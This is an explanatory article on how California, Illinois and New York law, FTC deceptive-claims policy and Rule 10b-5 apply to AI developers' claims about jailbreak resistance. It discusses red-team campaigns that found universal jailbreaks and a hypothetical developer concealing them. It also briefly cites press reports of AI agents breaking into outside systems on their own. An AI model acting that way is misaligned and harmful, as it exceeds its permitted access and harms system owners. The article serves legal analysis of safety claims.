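California, New York and Illinois also ban certain false or misleading statements by AI developers. In California and Illinois, a developer can't make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. These two states' bans would probably cover a claim that nobody can jailbreak a model's biological weapons safeguards, but probably not a similar claim about fraud or ordinary hacking, because they define catastrophic risk narrowly.

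A true statement can still be misleading, for example if Corvane announces the one clean campaign out of five and omits the four in which testers found a universal jailbreak. The ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Corvane would have trouble using this defense because it knew about the other four campaigns. It would have a much better chance if it had run one weak test and honestly overrated the result. The ban is therefore more useful against concealment than against poor testing. California lawmakers added the good-faith exemption during debate on the bill and also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The maximum in California is now $1 million per violation, while Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3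 million for later ones.

A researcher who breaks a safeguard can't sue the developer under these laws for overstating its strength. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits, and that in California only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties.

Employees are better placed to expose a misleading claim, since they may know about attack campaigns that the developer didn't publish. California and Illinois protect certain employees who report violations, but New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A bounty hunter under a confidentiality agreement is usually not an employee, so the people who broke the safeguard may have no protection under the Illinois act.

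### The reasonable-basis rule

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive claims about any product. Under its long-standing policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A claim made without one is deceptive even if it later turns out to be true.

How much evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts consider adequate. If a company says it has a particular kind of evidence, it must have at least that evidence. A developer that advertises 1,700 hours of red teaming without a successful attack therefore needs records that support both the hours and the result. If it also advertises "strong protection", it needs evidence that the test was good enough to support that conclusion.

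The FTC can demand the developer's records and show that they don't support the claim, even if nobody ever breaks the safeguard. This largely removes the need for outsiders to find a jailbreak to challenge a claim. The public usually sees those records only if the agency brings a case.

The closest precedent is a December 2024 case about facial recognition, in which the FTC accused the software company IntelliVision of lacking adequate evidence for several claims, including that its anti-spoofing technology kept people from fooling the system with a photo or video. That claim is similar to a developer's claim about jailbreaks because both say a system can withstand attack. In 2025, the FTC also acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general content, and that the detector's model had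 been trained on academic writing. Workado's mistake resembles testing one version of a safeguard and advertising another. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the claims.

In a case about jailbreaks, the FTC would also have to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' decisions, because a claim is deceptive only if it is. A bank choosing a chatbot may care a lot about jailbreaks, but someone who uses Claude to edit emails may not care whether a stranger can get weapons advice from it, and may even prefer a model that blocks less. The FTC would then have to show that the claim was specific enough to test. OpenAI could argue that calling GPT-5.6's safeguards its "most robust yet" is puffery, the legal term for a vague boast that no reasonable customer relies on. The FTC could reply that the phrase is a factual comparison with earlier models, which OpenAI should be able to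 support.

The FTC is investigating AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts. It opened the inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency subpoenaed both companies about two weeks later. The subpoenas seek documents about safeguards and safety incidents, as well as some marketing materials, according to an Axios source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC could use these to compare what the companies knew with what they claimed.

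The FTC's inquiry may not be about jailbreaks. Press coverage has focused on incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems on their own. On October 1, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), and it declined to say more when it confirmed the subpoenas. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws. No regulator is publicly known to have penalized a developer for overstating its model's resistance to jailbreaks.

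The FTC might also be able to enforce parts of the White House accord. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its safeguards and then never hires one, that statement could be deceptive even though the original promise was voluntary.

### What developers tell investors

Companies that sell shares also can't mislead investors about important facts. The main US rule, Rule 10b-5, covers private share sales as well as stock market trades. If investors would consider jailbreaks important, for instance because a break could force the company to withdraw its best-selling model, a false robustness claim could lead to a lawsuit. Investors who sue must also show that the company knew the claim was misleading or was reckless about it, and that the claim caused them to lose money.

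In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished half-truths, which can violate SEC Rule 10b-5(b), from silence, which generally does not. A developer that never mentions its jailbreak tests therefore usually has no duty under the rule to reveal a bad result. But if it tells investors about a test campaign that found no jailbreaks, it may also have to mention the campaigns that did.

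The best guide to how a court might treat a robustness claim is the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) lawsuit against SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had breached. In 2024, a federal judge let the SEC pursue its claim that a statement on the company's website had misrepresented its password and access controls. He dismissed the claims about more general assurances in press releases, blog posts and podcasts, which he considered puffery. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so there was no final ruling on the website statement.

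The distinction gives developers a reason to be vague. A developer's lawyer might well advise it to publish "Our most robust safeguards yet", which carries little legal risk, instead of "24 testers found no universal jailbreak in 2,100 hours", which could be proved false in court.
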